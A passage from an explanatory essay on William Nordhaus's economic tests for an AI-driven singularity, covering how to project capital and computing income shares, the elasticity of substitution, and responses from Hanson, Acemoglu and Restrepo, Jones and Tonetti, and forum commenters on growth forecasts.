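A commenter on the economist Robin Hanson's blog raised another possibility, that faster computing might mostly draw people, companies and countries into zero-sum contests. Two trading firms that each double their computing to beat the other have spent more and produced nothing extra. Computing's share of income would rise while its price fell, so σ would appear to be above one. Only the lack of productivity growth would show that the spending was going into such contests.

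### Missed warnings

A straight line is a bad way to project capital's share, because in Nordhaus's own model the share accelerates as higher output pays for more machines. Suppose σ is 1.25, machines improve 10% a year, people save a fifth of output and a tenth of the machines wear out each year. If capital starts with a third of income and a year's output is worth half the capital stock, capital's share reaches 42% after about 15 years. A straight line through those years puts an 80% share another 66 years away, but the model reaches it in about 42 more years.

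The error is much larger for an input that starts with a small share. If computing has 3% of income, its relative price falls 35% a year and σ is 1.25, its share would reach 50% in about 30 years, but a straight line drawn from the first year gives about 150. Plotting the logarithm of computing's share divided by everything else's share avoids this error, because it moves in a straight line as long as σ and the rate of price decline are constant. The Stanford tracker converts its shares in this way.

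In the same run of Nordhaus's model, output growth rises from 3.3% a year at the start to about 6% by the time capital's share has gone from a third to 42%. The American share has risen by the same amount since 2000 without any such acceleration in growth, so something other than his mechanism must have raised it.

However, no transformation of the data helps if σ itself changes. In Nordhaus's example, productivity doubles when a plane needs one pilot instead of two, but output per pilot becomes infinite when it needs none. Estimates of σ from past decades come from technologies that mostly reduced the labor a job needed without eliminating it. Even accurate estimates could therefore be a poor guide to what happens when AI takes over whole jobs.

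Nordhaus describes a reply from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who argue that innovation keeps creating new tasks for people, so by the time AI has mastered today's jobs, there will be others. He answers that sufficiently intelligent machines would automate tasks themselves, perhaps faster than new ones appear. One way to notice such a change early is to look at single industries, where it wouldn't be diluted by the rest of the economy. He tried this for American defence and found that pay's share of output had risen slightly over two decades, despite drones and robots.

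Very cheap automation might barely raise spending on computing. Suppose an insurer replaces a claims handler who earns $60,000 a year with an AI service that costs $3,000. If labour earns 60% of income, automating a third of all work at the same relative cost would raise computing's share by one percentage point, from 3% to 4%, before wages and output adjusted. That would still be below its peak in the dot-com boom. A low share can therefore mean either that computing does little or that it does a great deal for very little money. Output per hour would distinguish these cases once the displaced people had found other work.

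Hanson makes a more general objection in *Failed Singularity Model*, a post about an earlier draft of the paper. He accepts that the data reject most of Nordhaus's predictions, but points out that many other economic models of a singularity are possible, and asks whether anyone can find a simple one that fits better. Later work has supplied some candidates. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth can explode with a σ of 0.3, provided that firms keep automating new tasks. In their framework, better machines lower capital's share while further automation raises it, so the share might hardly change before growth explodes.

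This weakens the first, third and fifth of Nordhaus's tests. It weakens the second much less, because growth has to rise in any model of explosive growth, whatever happens to shares.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* asked whether Nordhaus's tests bear on forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. One commenter thought they did, and sorted the evidence into productivity growth that isn't rising and trends that would take a century or more. Based on such economic arguments, the commenter put the chance of a singularity by 2100 at under 50%, but still saw a meaningful chance of one soon.

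The post lists accelerating wages as a test, but it isn't among the six in the 2017 revision. Nordhaus still printed the wage figures in an appendix. Real wages in private business grew 2.6% a year in the 1990s and 1.5% a year in 2000–2013, so this test would have been negative too.

Others on the forum compared the paper with David Roodman's model, which fits a trend to a single quantity over a much longer history and allows for random shocks. The commenter who gave the estimate of under 50% didn't consider Nordhaus's method inherently more trustworthy than Roodman's, because it relies on a small amount of short-term data and strong assumptions about technology. The choice of period matters. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily for 150 years, but that growth in world output has accelerated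 greatly over the last 10,000 years.

A longer history doesn't automatically favour an explosion, though. For most of it, higher output fed more people, who produced more output and more ideas. That feedback weakened once richer families began having fewer children. The same commenter made a similar point about population, and added that slow growth tends to persist, which could delay any explosion by 20 to 40 years beyond Roodman's projection. The long record would be a good guide again only if AI could substitute for the missing people.

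Nordhaus expects warning signs of an approaching singularity to appear early enough for people to decide how to respond. That seems right if the change takes decades, as it does in his simulation. A faster change would leave much less time, because the data come late. For example, the income shares that Bontadini and colleagues published in April 2026 end in 2024. If the amount of computing in use doubled every year, it would quadruple during a two-year delay like that.
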